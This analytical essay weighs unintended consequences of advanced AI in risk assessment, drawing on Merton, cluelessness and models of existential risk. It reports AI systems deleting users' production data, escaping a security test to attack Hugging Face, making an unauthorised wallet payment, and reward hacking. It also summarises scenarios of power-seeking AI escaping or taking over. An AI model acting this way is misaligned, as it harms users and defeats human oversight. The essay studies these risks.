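# Unintended consequences of advanced AI and how much weight they deserve in risk assessment

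## What unintended consequences are and what it means to give them weight

In July 2026 three software developers complained that GPT-5.6 Sol, an AI model that writes and runs code, had deleted files and live data while working on their systems, as Ticong (2026) reported in *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*. OpenAI, which makes the model, confirmed the deletions and called them a rare mistake made in good faith, according to Jucan (2026) in *OpenAI admite că noul său model mai șterge din greșeală fișierele utilizatorilor*.

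An unintended consequence is an effect that an action was not meant to have. For example, OpenAI wanted a model that could work with more autonomy, and some users lost data in the deletions. The term also covers good effects. The same month, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) had escaped from a security test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) traces its experiment partly to that incident. The researchers wondered what agents that could coordinate for days without direction would do with a problem worth solving.

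Most of the argument about AI concerns its bad effects, especially how much they should count before anyone knows what they will be. The weight of a possible harm is how much it counts in a decision. It depends on the harm's estimated probability, its severity, and any extra allowance for ignorance or irreversible damage.

### Merton's five causes

The classic work on unintended consequences is *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936) by the American sociologist Robert K. Merton. Merton considered only cases where someone chooses between alternatives for a purpose, and he pointed out that unforeseen effects can be welcome. He warned of two problems in studying such effects afterwards. It is often hard to show that the action caused the effect, and people revise their account of what they were trying to do, like a rider who falls off his horse and says he was simply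 dismounting. The second problem matters for AI because outsiders know a developer's aims mostly from the developer's own statements.

Merton named five reasons people fail to foresee what their actions will do, and the plainest is ignorance. Nobody knows everything that bears on an action, and finding out takes time and effort that people need for other things. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a simple example from AI. Researchers rewarded agents with 0.02 points for each message they sent. Unsurprisingly, the agents began sending duplicate messages. They then began writing duplicate diary entries too, which earned no points and surprised the researchers.

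Error is a mistake in reasoning, and for Merton the typical mistake was to assume out of habit that what worked before will work again. Developers often train a model by having a program score its answers and reinforcing those that score well. This works as long as the program can distinguish good work from cheating. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who sees reason to believe that this method stopped working before the Hugging Face attack. In his account, the scoring program failed to detect successful cheating and rewarded it, which made the model more likely to cheat again.

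Merton's third cause is immediate interest, where someone wants the near result so much that they do not consider what else might follow. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, describe the self-driving Uber car that killed a person in 2018. The car detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that over-sensitive braking would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the project.

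Basic values can have the same effect without self-interest, because a person who feels bound to act in a certain way may never ask what follows. Merton's example was the Protestant ethic, which demanded work and saving. These built up wealth, and the wealth then weakened the discipline that had produced it. A belief that software should be free to all could have a similar effect in AI. Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, imagine developers who give away an advice chatbot after a successful six-month trial. More than half of people in their twenties end up using it, and whole groups of friends get the same advice to step back from their stressors, so they leave jobs and colleges together.

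The last cause is that a prediction can change what it predicts. Merton was thinking of predictions that defeat themselves, such as Marx's prediction of growing misery among workers, which helped to spur the labour organising that averted it. A prediction can also help to make itself true. In another of Critch and Russell's stories, employers use an algorithm to screen out applicants who are likely to be arrested. The rejected applicants, short of money, turn to theft more often, and their arrests feed back into the algorithm as confirmation.

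### Unintended is not the same as unanticipated

The word "unanticipated" in Merton's title does not fit the Uber case well. The engineers did not intend anyone's death, but they presumably knew that emergency brakes prevent serious crashes, and so had some idea of the danger.

Merton wrote about unanticipated consequences, meaning effects that the people acting did not foresee. Later social scientists mostly wrote "unintended" instead and treated the two words as synonyms. In *Unintended but Not Unanticipated Consequences* (2015), Frank de Zwart argued that this hides a common class of effects, those that people foresee, do not want, and allow anyway. When the two words are treated as synonyms, a decision-maker who accepted a known side effect can pass it off as bad luck. Keeping them separate distinguishes three kinds of effects: intended, foreseen but unintended, and unforeseen.

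Some effects are foreseen but accepted, and the GPT-5.6 deletions come close to this. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the model, says that GPT-5.6 had a greater tendency than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, to go beyond what users intended, though at low absolute rates. On a test of whether a model avoids overwriting a user's data, Sol scored 0.83 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.88. OpenAI had deployed earlier models with extra cautionary instructions, but for GPT-5.6 it relied on training alone so that the model could act more autonomously. It considered the result strong enough for release. OpenAI foresaw a general tendency, not any particular developer's lost database, so how far the deletions count as foreseen depends partly on how specifically one describes them.

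Other effects are foreseeable, but nobody foresees them. Critch and Russell tell a story about an email assistant that drafts replies and explains them privately to the user. It learns from whether people send its drafts, and people send more of them when the explanation makes them nervous about the other person. Over some years, a large part of the population becomes anxious and distrustful. The developers later wish they had asked users how they felt about their email. The effect was foreseeable because they could easily have surveyed users, but nobody did.

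The third grade holds effects that nobody could have foreseen at the time. The duplicate diary entries are a plausible candidate, since the researchers had no evident reason to expect that rewarding one behaviour would reinforce another that merely resembled it. It is hard to be sure, because almost anything looks predictable afterwards. Once researchers have published such an effect, later teams that encounter it can no longer call it unforeseeable.

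The right response to a harm depends on whether people foresaw it or could have. If they foresaw it and accepted it, the dispute is over whether they judged well and who should answer for the result. If they missed a harm they could have foreseen, more testing would have helped. If no one could have foreseen it, developers can rely only on measures that work without knowing what is coming, such as monitoring a system closely in use and keeping the ability to switch it off.

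### Accidents, misuse and structural effects

Writers on AI risk usually sort harms by how they come about. For some years the standard division was between accidents, in which a system behaves in a way its makers did not want, such as a self-driving car misreading the road, and misuse, in which someone uses a system to do harm, such as by forging political videos. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that this division covers only the last step in a chain of causes. They added structural risk, which is harm that arises because a technology changes incentives and institutions, though nobody misbehaves and nothing malfunctions.

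Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the First World War as an illustration. On one prominent reading, European railways helped cause and widen the war because their interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise fast and completely or not at all. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered, but in this account the trains ran as designed. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare such cases to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set off the slide. Their AI example is nuclear deterrence. If AI made it easier to track missiles and submarines, a state might fear losing its ability to strike back and so escalate early in a crisis, even if no AI system took part in the fighting.

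Critch and Russell instead classify risks by accountability and intention. They ask five yes-or-no questions: whether one group is accountable for the technology, whether its creators expected a major impact, whether they expected a substantial risk, whether they meant to harm anyone, and whether they were acting for a state. The answers define six types of risk. The last column of the table below matches each type to the nearest of the three categories, though the fit is loose.

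| Type in *TASRA* | What happens | Did the creators expect a substantial risk? | Did they intend harm? | Nearest category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion of responsibility | Many parties' systems interact, and no one group is accountable | No single group to ask | No single group to ask | Structural effect |
| Bigger than expected | A product meant to have little impact has a great deal | No | No | Accident |
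| Worse than expected | A product meant to do large-scale good does harm | No | No | Accident |
| Willful indifference | The creators see the risk and carry on for profit or influence | Yes | No | Between accident and misuse |
| Criminal weaponization | Criminals build AI to do harm | Yes | Yes | Misuse |
| State weaponization | States use AI in war or law enforcement | Yes | Yes | Misuse |

Unintended consequences include accidents and structural effects, where nobody intends the harm, but not misuse, where someone does. (Misuse is also a side effect from the developer's point of view, and a developer deciding whether to release a model has to consider it, but dealing with an adversary requires different tools.) The row for willful indifference is de Zwart's neglected class under another name, and it is the hardest case for the older division into accidents and misuse. In the comments on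 *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a forum post on existential risk, one commenter reads the post as saying that much of the danger lies in events that are negligent but not intended, which are neither accidents nor misuse. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replies that the word "accident" need not excuse anyone, since people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing for them.

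The boundaries of the structural category are also unclear. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* concedes that they will be vague if the label means risks in which structural causes are especially important, and that some of these risks overlap with the other two categories. The Uber crash, for example, was both an accident on the road and a structural effect in the company, and a remedy aimed only at the car's software would not have addressed the reason the brake was off.

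### Why probability times severity runs out

The usual way to give a harm weight is to multiply its probability by its severity. For several possible harms one adds up the products:

expected loss = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + … + pₙsₙ

Here each p is the probability of one harm and each s is its size, in money, lives or some other unit. A one-in-a-hundred chance of losing $1 million counts for $10,000. The method works well for harms that people have described and can count. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI had the model generate new replies to past conversations, labelled the results, and estimated that 8.6 of every 100,000 conversation turns would break its harassment policy. That estimate required a definition of harassment and a way to recognise it.

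A harm that nobody has described has no estimated probability or severity. Leaving it out of the sum gives it a weight of zero, which is a strong claim. The alternative is to add a term for "everything else", but its value is hard to choose. One assessor might guess a 1 in 100 chance of a $10 billion loss, which gives an expected loss of $100 million. Another might guess a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $100 million loss, which gives $10,000. Both did the arithmetic correctly, and no test of the system will show which guess is closer to the truth, because a test has to look for a specific harm.

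Past experience narrows the range of reasonable estimates a little. If one in five earlier releases of similar systems brought a harmful surprise, one in five is a reasonable starting guess for the next release. But that guess depends on a judgment about which systems count as similar, which is least clear when a system can do things its predecessors could not. Past surprises are also a weak guide to how bad the worst one could be.

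### Acting before the evidence is in

The best-known response to this difficulty is the precautionary principle, the rule that serious possible harm can justify protective action before the evidence is conclusive. It grew out of German environmental law in the 1970s and has many wordings. Under the mild version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments may not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to put off cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. The 1998 Wingspread statement went further and put the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. The United Nations' 1982 World Charter for Nature was stricter still. Under it, an activity should not proceed if people do not fully understand its potential adverse effects.

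The difference between these wordings is large for harms that nobody has described. The Rio version relaxes the demand for certainty, but somebody still has to identify a threat. Only the stricter kind covers dangers that nobody has identified, and it draws most of the objections, chiefly that it could forbid nearly anything new. Any rule of this sort also has to balance false alarms, where people act early against a risk that later proves not to exist, against missed warnings, where nobody acts on early evidence of a real harm.

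Waiting also makes a technology harder to change, as David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, a technology is easy to change, but people cannot yet tell what its effects will be. By the time the effects are clear, businesses and habits have formed around it, and change is slow and expensive. This is known as the Collingridge dilemma. Collingridge proposed proceeding by trial and error in small steps, with flexible designs, so that people learn quickly and mistakes do little damage. Staged release applies the same idea to AI. A developer gives a system to a few users first and widens access as evidence of safety comes in.

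The approach depends on noticing mistakes before taking the next step, and AI developers do not always notice them in time. On 26 June 2026, during testing, a model in the GPT-5.6 Sol family found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it and used it to make an unauthorised payment. Forlini reports that OpenAI discovered this in September, about two months after releasing GPT-5.6 to the public.

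A lag like that matters more if the technology is changing quickly, and AI progress now comes from several sources at once: more computing power, better algorithms, new data, new training methods, and AI systems that do AI research. The first question is whether unintended consequences matter more when progress comes from many sources than when it comes from one. The second is what we can learn from earlier technologies about how often such consequences occur, how bad they are and who foresaw them. The third is how cautious AI developers should be, given that they must decide before they know what the harm would be.

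## Whether many sources of AI progress make unintended consequences more important

There are four arguments that unintended consequences matter more when AI improves in many ways at once. More sources of progress give more chances for something to go wrong. The resulting harms can make each other worse. Closing off one source leaves the others open. And when there are many possible harms, each gets less study.

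### Where the progress comes from

Progress in the first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous body of text, comes from computing power, algorithms and data. In 2024 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the computing power used to train leading models was growing four to five times a year. It also estimated that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, and that developers would use up public human-written text between 2026 and 2032.

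Developers can also improve a model substantially after that first stage, by training it further or by using more computation per answer. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had raised a model's score on a mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71.0% through further training in which a program scored the model's answers. The score rose to 86.7%, without further training, when DeepSeek had the model attempt each problem many times and took the most common answer. Today's models are far better at mathematics than this.

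Tools are another source of AI progress, because a model that can run programs, search the web and work for hours as an agent can do things it could not do by only writing text. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that the abilities most useful for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

AI systems now do part of AI research. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Their ability is uneven. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that they succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model for users).

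METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks in 2026 examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. METR's researchers were confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and they tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. The estimated speedup is uncertain. It ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analysed the tests, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so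 outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

Finally, AI has many competing developers. Some of them release open-weight models, publishing the numbers that make up the trained model so that anyone can run or change it. DeepSeek did this with its mathematics model. Once people have copied such a model, its developer cannot withdraw it.

These eight sources overlap a good deal. AI systems that do research improve AI largely by finding better algorithms and running experiments, which requires computing power. Developers read each other's papers and hire each other's staff. Any calculation that treats the sources as independent is therefore wrong to some degree.

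### More chances to go wrong

To keep the numbers round, suppose that there are ten independent sources of progress, and that each has a 2% chance of causing serious harm that nobody planned. The chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − 0.98¹⁰ = 18.3%

This is about nine times the risk from a single source. But if all ten would do harm only through one shared cause, such as the automatic scoring that Yoshua Bengio blames for the attack on Hugging Face, the total would stay at 2%, because that cause either does damage or does not. The truth is presumably somewhere in between. If half of each source's risk were its own and half came from a shared cause, the total would be about 10.5%.

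A shared cause makes it less likely that anything goes wrong, but the 2% is then the chance of all ten harms occurring together, compared with about 1 in 10¹⁷ if the sources are independent. The expected number of harms is 0.2 in either case, so the expected loss is also the same if the harms simply add up. But if society could cope with one or two failures and not with ten, the shared cause would be worse.

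In *Brain dump on the diversity of AI risk*, the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein describes a shared cause of this kind. Much of society depends on people pursuing a target that stands in for what others want from them. American presidential candidates, for example, pursue electoral votes, which is supposed to put people in office who serve the public. Such arrangements work partly because nobody is very good at hitting the target. AI could make people much better at it in many institutions at once, and Sohl-Dickstein expects many of those institutions to break together, in ways nobody has predicted. The mechanism is plausible, but Sohl-Dickstein gives no data on how often greater efficiency has broken institutions in the past.

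A more basic problem with the counting argument is that one can always make the list longer. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, points out that one could divide the harm from disinformation into harm from disinformation spread on Monday, on Tuesday, and so on. Similarly, "better algorithms" could count as one source of progress or fifty. But anyone who splits a source must also split its risk. Ten parts with a 0.2% risk each give a total of 1 − 0.998¹⁰, or 2.0%, the same as the undivided source.

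The number of sources of AI progress matters less than whether a new source adds a risk that was not there before. Giving models tools clearly added such a risk, because a model that only writes text cannot delete a customer's database. Computing power and algorithms are closer to substitutes. Either one lets a developer train a stronger model for the same money, and the stronger model would probably fail in much the same ways.

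Additional sources of AI progress therefore make unintended consequences more important if they add new ways to fail, but hardly do so if they replace one another.

### Harms that make each other worse

Ten sources form 45 pairs. If each pair adds an independent 0.2% chance of a serious harm that neither source would cause alone, the total rises from 18.3% to

1 − 0.98¹⁰ × 0.998⁴⁵ = 25.3%

The number of pairs grows faster than the number of sources. Twenty sources form 190 pairs, which brings the total to 54.4%, compared with 33.2% from counting the sources alone. But the result is sensitive to how many of the pairs interact. If only ten of the original 45 do, the total is 19.9%, barely more than with no interaction.

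Bales makes the fullest case that such interactions could be serious. Bales's concern is a polycrisis, a set of crises that together do more damage than they would have done separately. Bales argues that AI will plausibly cause several kinds of harm, including cyberattacks, disinformation, unemployment and concentrated wealth, and that some of these will weaken society's ability to deal with the rest. Inequality and job losses could cause unrest that leaves governments less able to act. Responding to one harm could use up the people and money needed for another, just as Covid left Britain's health system with little spare capacity. Rich people could insulate themselves from the damage and so have less reason to fix it. Disinformation could make it harder for people to agree on what the problem is. Bales thinks that harms compounding in this way could end in an existential catastrophe, meaning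 the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

Bales argues that this is plausible but does not estimate its probability. Bales also looks only at cases that go badly, while acknowledging that interactions can reduce harm. For example, a dramatic accident might lead to careful regulation that prevents other harms. Some of the 45 pairs would then subtract from the total.

This argument also doesn't show that the number of sources of progress matters, because the harms Bales describes interact with each other whatever produced them. If only computing power were improving, and it gave us AI that could spread disinformation, replace workers and break into networks, the same polycrisis could follow.

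A better argument for the link is that sources of AI progress can accelerate each other. Better algorithms make AI research assistants more capable, and the assistants then help find better algorithms. Bales assumes that change will stay slow enough for people to keep up, at least with the help of AI tools. This acceleration makes that assumption less likely to hold, because institutions would have less time to recover from one harm before the next. METR's estimate of a doubled pace at Anthropic is some evidence that the acceleration has begun, though it comes from one company and covers tasks with clear answers.

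### Closing one route leaves the others open

In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They do not affect the newer American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which rest on different mathematics. The companies see no immediate threat to the public. Both are withholding their methods and moving their own systems to the newer standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

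A smaller precedent came in July. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes improved attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in use.

If either company had stopped its research in the summer, the other would presumably still have found weaknesses. Stopping one developer reduces risk less when there are many others. For example, suppose each developer has a 50% chance of making a dangerous discovery within a year. If there is only one developer, stopping it cuts the risk from 50% to zero. If there are five and their chances are independent, stopping one cuts the risk from 96.9% to 93.8%.

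The developers' chances are probably not independent, since they use similar methods and know the same mathematics. This overlap lowered the total risk in the counting argument, but here it makes matters worse. If all of them could make a discovery at about the same time, removing one developer changes almost nothing.

The same thing happens with technical sources of progress. Suppose governments froze the amount of computing power anyone could use to train a model. If algorithms kept improving at the rate Epoch AI estimated, after two years a developer under the limit could train a model that would have needed eight times as much computing power when the freeze began.

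Citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, Anthropic and OpenAI argue from their findings that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. Both companies want to continue their research, so they have an interest in this being true. They also leave out timing. Even if an adversary would eventually make the same discoveries, a six-month delay would help anyone still replacing vulnerable systems. This does not settle whether the benefits of restraint by a single developer outweigh the drawbacks.

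Having many sources of AI progress strengthens the case for protections that work wherever the danger comes from. New cryptographic standards, for example, protect a bank's messages whether the attack comes from Anthropic, OpenAI or a foreign intelligence service.

### Attention spread thin

If 100 researchers study ten unplanned harms from AI, there are ten researchers for each harm on average. If the 45 possible pairs of harms also need study, there are 55 topics and fewer than two researchers for each.

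METR's work at Anthropic gives a sense of how much effort it can take to examine one source of AI progress at one company. Its team reviewed internal data on models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed roughly 15 employees. In November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low. It thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, but could not say for certain, despite having far better access than most outsiders get.

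Companies and governments can increase the attention available by hiring more people, and some precautions cover many harms at once. For example, someone who monitors an agent's actions can catch a deleted database or an unauthorised payment without having studied either in advance. The overload that Bales describes is harder to fix because courts, regulators and hospitals take years to expand.

Of the four arguments, this one bears most directly on whether people foresee the effects of AI. In Critch and Russell's example, an email assistant made people anxious because nobody ran an easy survey that could have revealed the problem. If the number of products grows but the number of people checking them doesn't, more such surveys go undone, and foreseeable effects come as a surprise.

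### Many routes or many steps

The most explicit calculations in this area concern existential catastrophe, the extreme end of unintended harm. The researchers who attempt them disagree about whether to model the risk as disjunctive or conjunctive. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* explains that in a disjunctive model, any one of several conditions is enough for disaster, so disaster is at least as likely as the most likely condition. In a conjunctive model, all the conditions must hold, so disaster is at most as likely as the least likely one. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, models the risk from AI disjunctively.

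In *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, Kaj Sotala describes the standard story, in which a research group builds a generally intelligent AI that becomes superintelligent, escapes and takes over the world. Sotala thinks that people who concentrate on this story will miss others. An AI would not need to be superintelligent if it were good enough at one dangerous thing, such as cyberwarfare or manipulating people. It would not need to escape if its owners released it for profit, or if they kept it confined but followed all its advice. One scenario depends on there being many developers. Several fairly weak AI systems each expect a rival to overtake them, so they act against humans early, even though they are unlikely to succeed, and do catastrophic damage before anyone contains them.

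*Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) uses a conjunctive model, which multiplies the probabilities of several steps. This gives a low total even when each step is likely. For example, six steps at 65% each give 7.5%. The table below lists Carlsmith's six steps and the probability of each given the ones before it. The last column is a rough judgment of how additional sources of progress would affect each step.

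| Step, by 2070 | Carlsmith's probability | Would more sources of progress raise it? |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that is highly capable, makes plans and understands how power works | 65% | Yes, since progress can continue if one source stalls |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | Perhaps, through competition |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | Unclear |
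| Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Yes, since some developers will be careless |
| This grows until humanity permanently loses power | 40% | Unclear |
| The loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | No |

Multiplying Carlsmith's probabilities for the steps gives a risk of about 5%. Carlsmith called this estimate highly unstable and by May 2022 had raised it to more than 10%. With the original numbers, making the first step certain raises the total only to 7.9%, and also raising the fourth step to 80% brings it to 9.7%. On this model, extra sources of progress could nearly double the risk, but they could not make it large unless they also affected how hard AI is to make safe or how well people respond once things go wrong.

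The two kinds of model are compatible because a disaster can have several routes, each of which takes several steps. If there are six independent routes, each with six steps at 65%, the chance that at least one leads to disaster is 37.5%. Carlsmith acknowledges that the six-step estimate is a lower bound because power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe without every step being true.

*AI Survival Stories*, by Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne, describes four ways humanity might survive: science might hit a barrier before AI becomes extremely powerful, humanity might ban the research, powerful AI might have goals that lead it to leave us alone, or people might reliably detect and disable any system that threatens them. Destruction requires all four layers of protection to fail, so the model is conjunctive, but the resulting probability need not be low. If each layer has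 a 90% chance of working when the earlier ones have failed, the chance of destruction is 0.01%. It rises to 6.25% if each layer has a 50% chance of working, and to 65.6% if each has a 10% chance.

Having many sources of progress weakens two of these layers in particular. A scientific barrier has to stop every source that could advance AI on its own, and a ban has to bind every developer. If having many sources reduced the chance that each of these two layers works from 50% to 25%, and the other two stayed at 50%, the risk of destruction would rise from 6.25% to 14.1%.

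Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne also apply a version of the counting argument to time. They consider survival over thousands of years, with different AI systems running in different places under different kinds of oversight, and argue that small risks accumulate. For instance, a risk of 0.1% a year comes to 63% over a thousand years if the years are independent. They anticipate the reply that AI will also make AI safer, and answer that safety and danger will not increase in step, so there will be periods when precautions lag behind a new ability. This argument is persuasive over millennia but supports much weaker conclusions about the next decade.

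### Long lists inflate estimates

A list of ten ways AI could go wrong is more alarming than the statement that AI might go wrong, even if the two cover the same events. Psychologists call this the unpacking effect, and Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler demonstrated it in *Support Theory* (1994). They asked Stanford students how likely it was that a death in the United States had various causes. The average estimate for natural causes was 58%, but when students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the estimates added up to 73%. For unnatural causes, the figure rose from 32% to 53%.

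The unpacking effect is a serious objection to disjunctive models, because a reader who has just read Sotala's list of routes will probably give a higher figure than one who has not. But the effect does not show that the higher figure is wrong. More than nine in ten American deaths were from natural causes, so unpacking made the students' estimates more accurate for natural deaths and less accurate for unnatural ones.

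People also tend to underestimate the problems that a list leaves out. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start. When they left out several major causes, people moved only a small part of the missing probability to the category "all other problems". People assessing AI could make the same mistake, since the harms that nobody has described all belong in that category.

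Long chains of steps have the opposite bias. Carlsmith notes that people are reluctant to give any step a very high probability, so each added step tends to pull the total down. People may also not fully imagine that the earlier steps have come true, and so treat the steps as less connected than they are. Small changes in the probability of each step greatly affect the total. Six steps at 75% each give 17.8%, more than twice the result at 65%. Carlsmith tried to correct for the bias by redoing the estimate with fewer steps, each worded positively, but doubted that it helped much after growing used to the original six. It is still easy to compare the estimates from a long list, a long chain and a direct guess at the total, and if they differ widely, none of them deserves much confidence.

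### More defenders, more warning and more misuse

More sources of progress also bring more people and systems working on defence. Anthropic and OpenAI test their models on cryptography partly so that defenders learn of weaknesses early, and in this case the US government and the companies had time to act. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August on a letter in which technology companies said AI was already giving defenders new ways to fix weaknesses. They also predicted that attacks by AI would become more frequent and more complicated in the months ahead.

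If ten independent sources each carry a 2% risk, defenders would have to cut each source's risk to about 0.2% to bring the total down to the 2% from a single source. Halving each risk to 1% would still leave a total of 9.6%. A tenfold reduction may be possible where one fix protects everybody, as a new cryptographic standard does, but it is harder to imagine for job losses or disinformation.

A warning helps only if somebody acts on it. The Inquirer also reported that OpenAI had acknowledged it could have reacted sooner to prevent the attack on Hugging Face. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne raise the possibility that a successful defence can remove the warning. In their example, a safety system stops an AI from destroying a small city. Because nothing happens, nobody restricts AI research, and a later AI gets past the same safety system and destroys humanity. They conclude that preventing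 an accident can have a hidden downside, not that people should let accidents happen.

The last objection is that the same progress that produces unintended harm also helps people who want to do harm. Open-weight models help them especially, since users can remove the safeguards. Suppose that each of ten independent sources carries a 2% risk of serious misuse and a 2% risk of serious unintended harm. The total risk of each is then 18.3%, so unintended harm still makes up half of the two combined. If the risk of misuse were 4% per source, its total would be 33.5%, and unintended harm would make up only about 35% of the two combined.

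The increase in total risk matters to a developer deciding how much to spend on safety overall. How to divide a fixed safety budget between accidents and attackers depends on their shares of the risk, and the number of sources gives no general reason to move money towards accidents. Interactions between sources are the most likely exception, because few people cause them deliberately. If the 45 pairs added their 0.2% each to unintended harm and nothing to misuse, then at equal starting risks the unintended share would rise from 50% to 58%.

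## How decision theory and economics weigh harms that nobody can yet describe

There is a respectable argument for giving no weight to harms that nobody can describe. If people know nothing about an effect, it could as easily be good as bad. Releasing an AI model could lead to disaster through a long chain of accidents, but withholding it could do so just as easily. The unknown effects then cancel out, and a developer should decide based on the effects it can foresee.

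### Whether unknown effects cancel out

The argument grew out of a dispute in ethics over whether only consequences make an action right or wrong. The philosopher James Lenman attacked that view in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000). According to the summary in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman* (2009), many important actions affect which people come to exist, and so have enormous consequences that nobody can trace. The foreseeable consequences are tiny by comparison. Lenman concluded that people who judge actions only by their consequences have no idea what they ought to do.

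Hilary Greaves shows in *Cluelessness* (2016) that even ordinary actions can have far-reaching effects that nobody can foresee. Someone who stops to help an old lady across the road delays other people by a few seconds. Some of them will conceive a child that day, and a few seconds' delay almost certainly means a different child. Everything that child does is then partly a result of helping the old lady. A chatbot that keeps millions of people at their desks for an extra minute has the same kind of effect on a much larger scale.

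Greaves argues that an action's unforeseen effects neither fade with time nor actually cancel out. Suppose an action has 10,000 such effects, each equally likely to be worth +1 or −1, independently of the others. Most of them offset each other, but the total will typically be about 100 away from zero, and this typical gap grows with the square root of the number of effects. An action with a foreseeable benefit of 5 could easily do more harm than good overall without anyone ever finding out.

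But people have to decide based on what they can expect beforehand, and the expected value of each of those 10,000 effects is zero. Helping the old lady might lead to an extra dictator in the 22nd century, but walking past her might too, and there is no reason to think one is more likely than the other. The decision therefore depends on the foreseeable effects.

This reply relies on the principle of indifference, the rule that people should give possibilities equal probabilities when they have no reason to think one more likely than another. Lenman rejected the principle, as many philosophers do, because the probabilities depend on how one divides up the possibilities. Under the principle, a book about to be taken from a shelf of single-coloured books has a one-half chance of being red if the possibilities are "red" and "not red", but a much lower chance if each colour counts separately.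 Greaves accepts that the principle fails as a universal rule, but thinks it still holds when the possibilities are mirror images of each other, as they are at the roadside.

The same problem arises with the unknown effects of AI. If we divide the possibilities into "good" and "bad", the principle of indifference gives each a probability of one half. If we divide them into "good", "mildly bad" and "catastrophic", it makes a bad effect twice as likely as a good one. Neither division is obviously more natural.

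### Whether the effects of AI are symmetric

Greaves calls the roadside case simple cluelessness. She contrasts it with complex cluelessness, in which there are reasons to think one option's unforeseen effects will tend to be better, different reasons to think they will tend to be worse, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other. Her example is a charity that distributes bednets to prevent malaria. Saving children's lives probably changes the population size for generations, which may matter more than the lives saved. There are serious arguments both that the world has too many people and that it has too few, but they rest on different evidence and are not symmetrical.

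AI has effects of both kinds. A chatbot's restaurant advice may change which couples meet, but this is a case of simple cluelessness, and a developer can ignore it. There are reasons to expect some of the other unknown effects to lean towards harm. Developers look hard for benefits and advertise the ones they find, so the effects that nobody has described probably include a disproportionate share of harms. A model trained to maximize an automatic score will also tend to depart from its developers' wishes in ways that raise the score, with no matching tendency to depart from them in ways that help users.

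There are also reasons to expect good effects. Users find uses that developers never thought of. People also copy the surprises they like and try to stop the ones they don't, so even if good and bad surprises were equally common at first, the good ones would tend to last longer. That depends on people noticing the bad ones and being able to stop them.

The bias in what developers advertise and the ingenuity of users are too different to cancel by symmetry, and nobody knows how to weigh one against the other, which is the position Greaves describes. The argument for zero weight therefore works for the butterfly effects of AI but not for most of the effects that people worry about. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* rejects the distinction between simple and complex cases. If it is right, the argument fails for butterfly effects too.

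Unknown harms do not necessarily deserve a large weight. Greaves explores the idea that someone who cannot foresee an action's effects should hold a set of probability estimates instead of one. For example, suppose that the known effects of releasing a model are worth +10 compared with holding it back. One reasonable estimate puts the unknown effects at +5 and another puts them at −20, so the release is worth 15 or −10. Neither a permissive rule nor a strict one settles what the developer should do. The permissive rule allows any option unless some alternative is better on every estimate, so the developer may either release the model or hold it back. The strict rule forbids an option if some alternative is better on any estimate, so the developer may do neither.

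### Keeping options open

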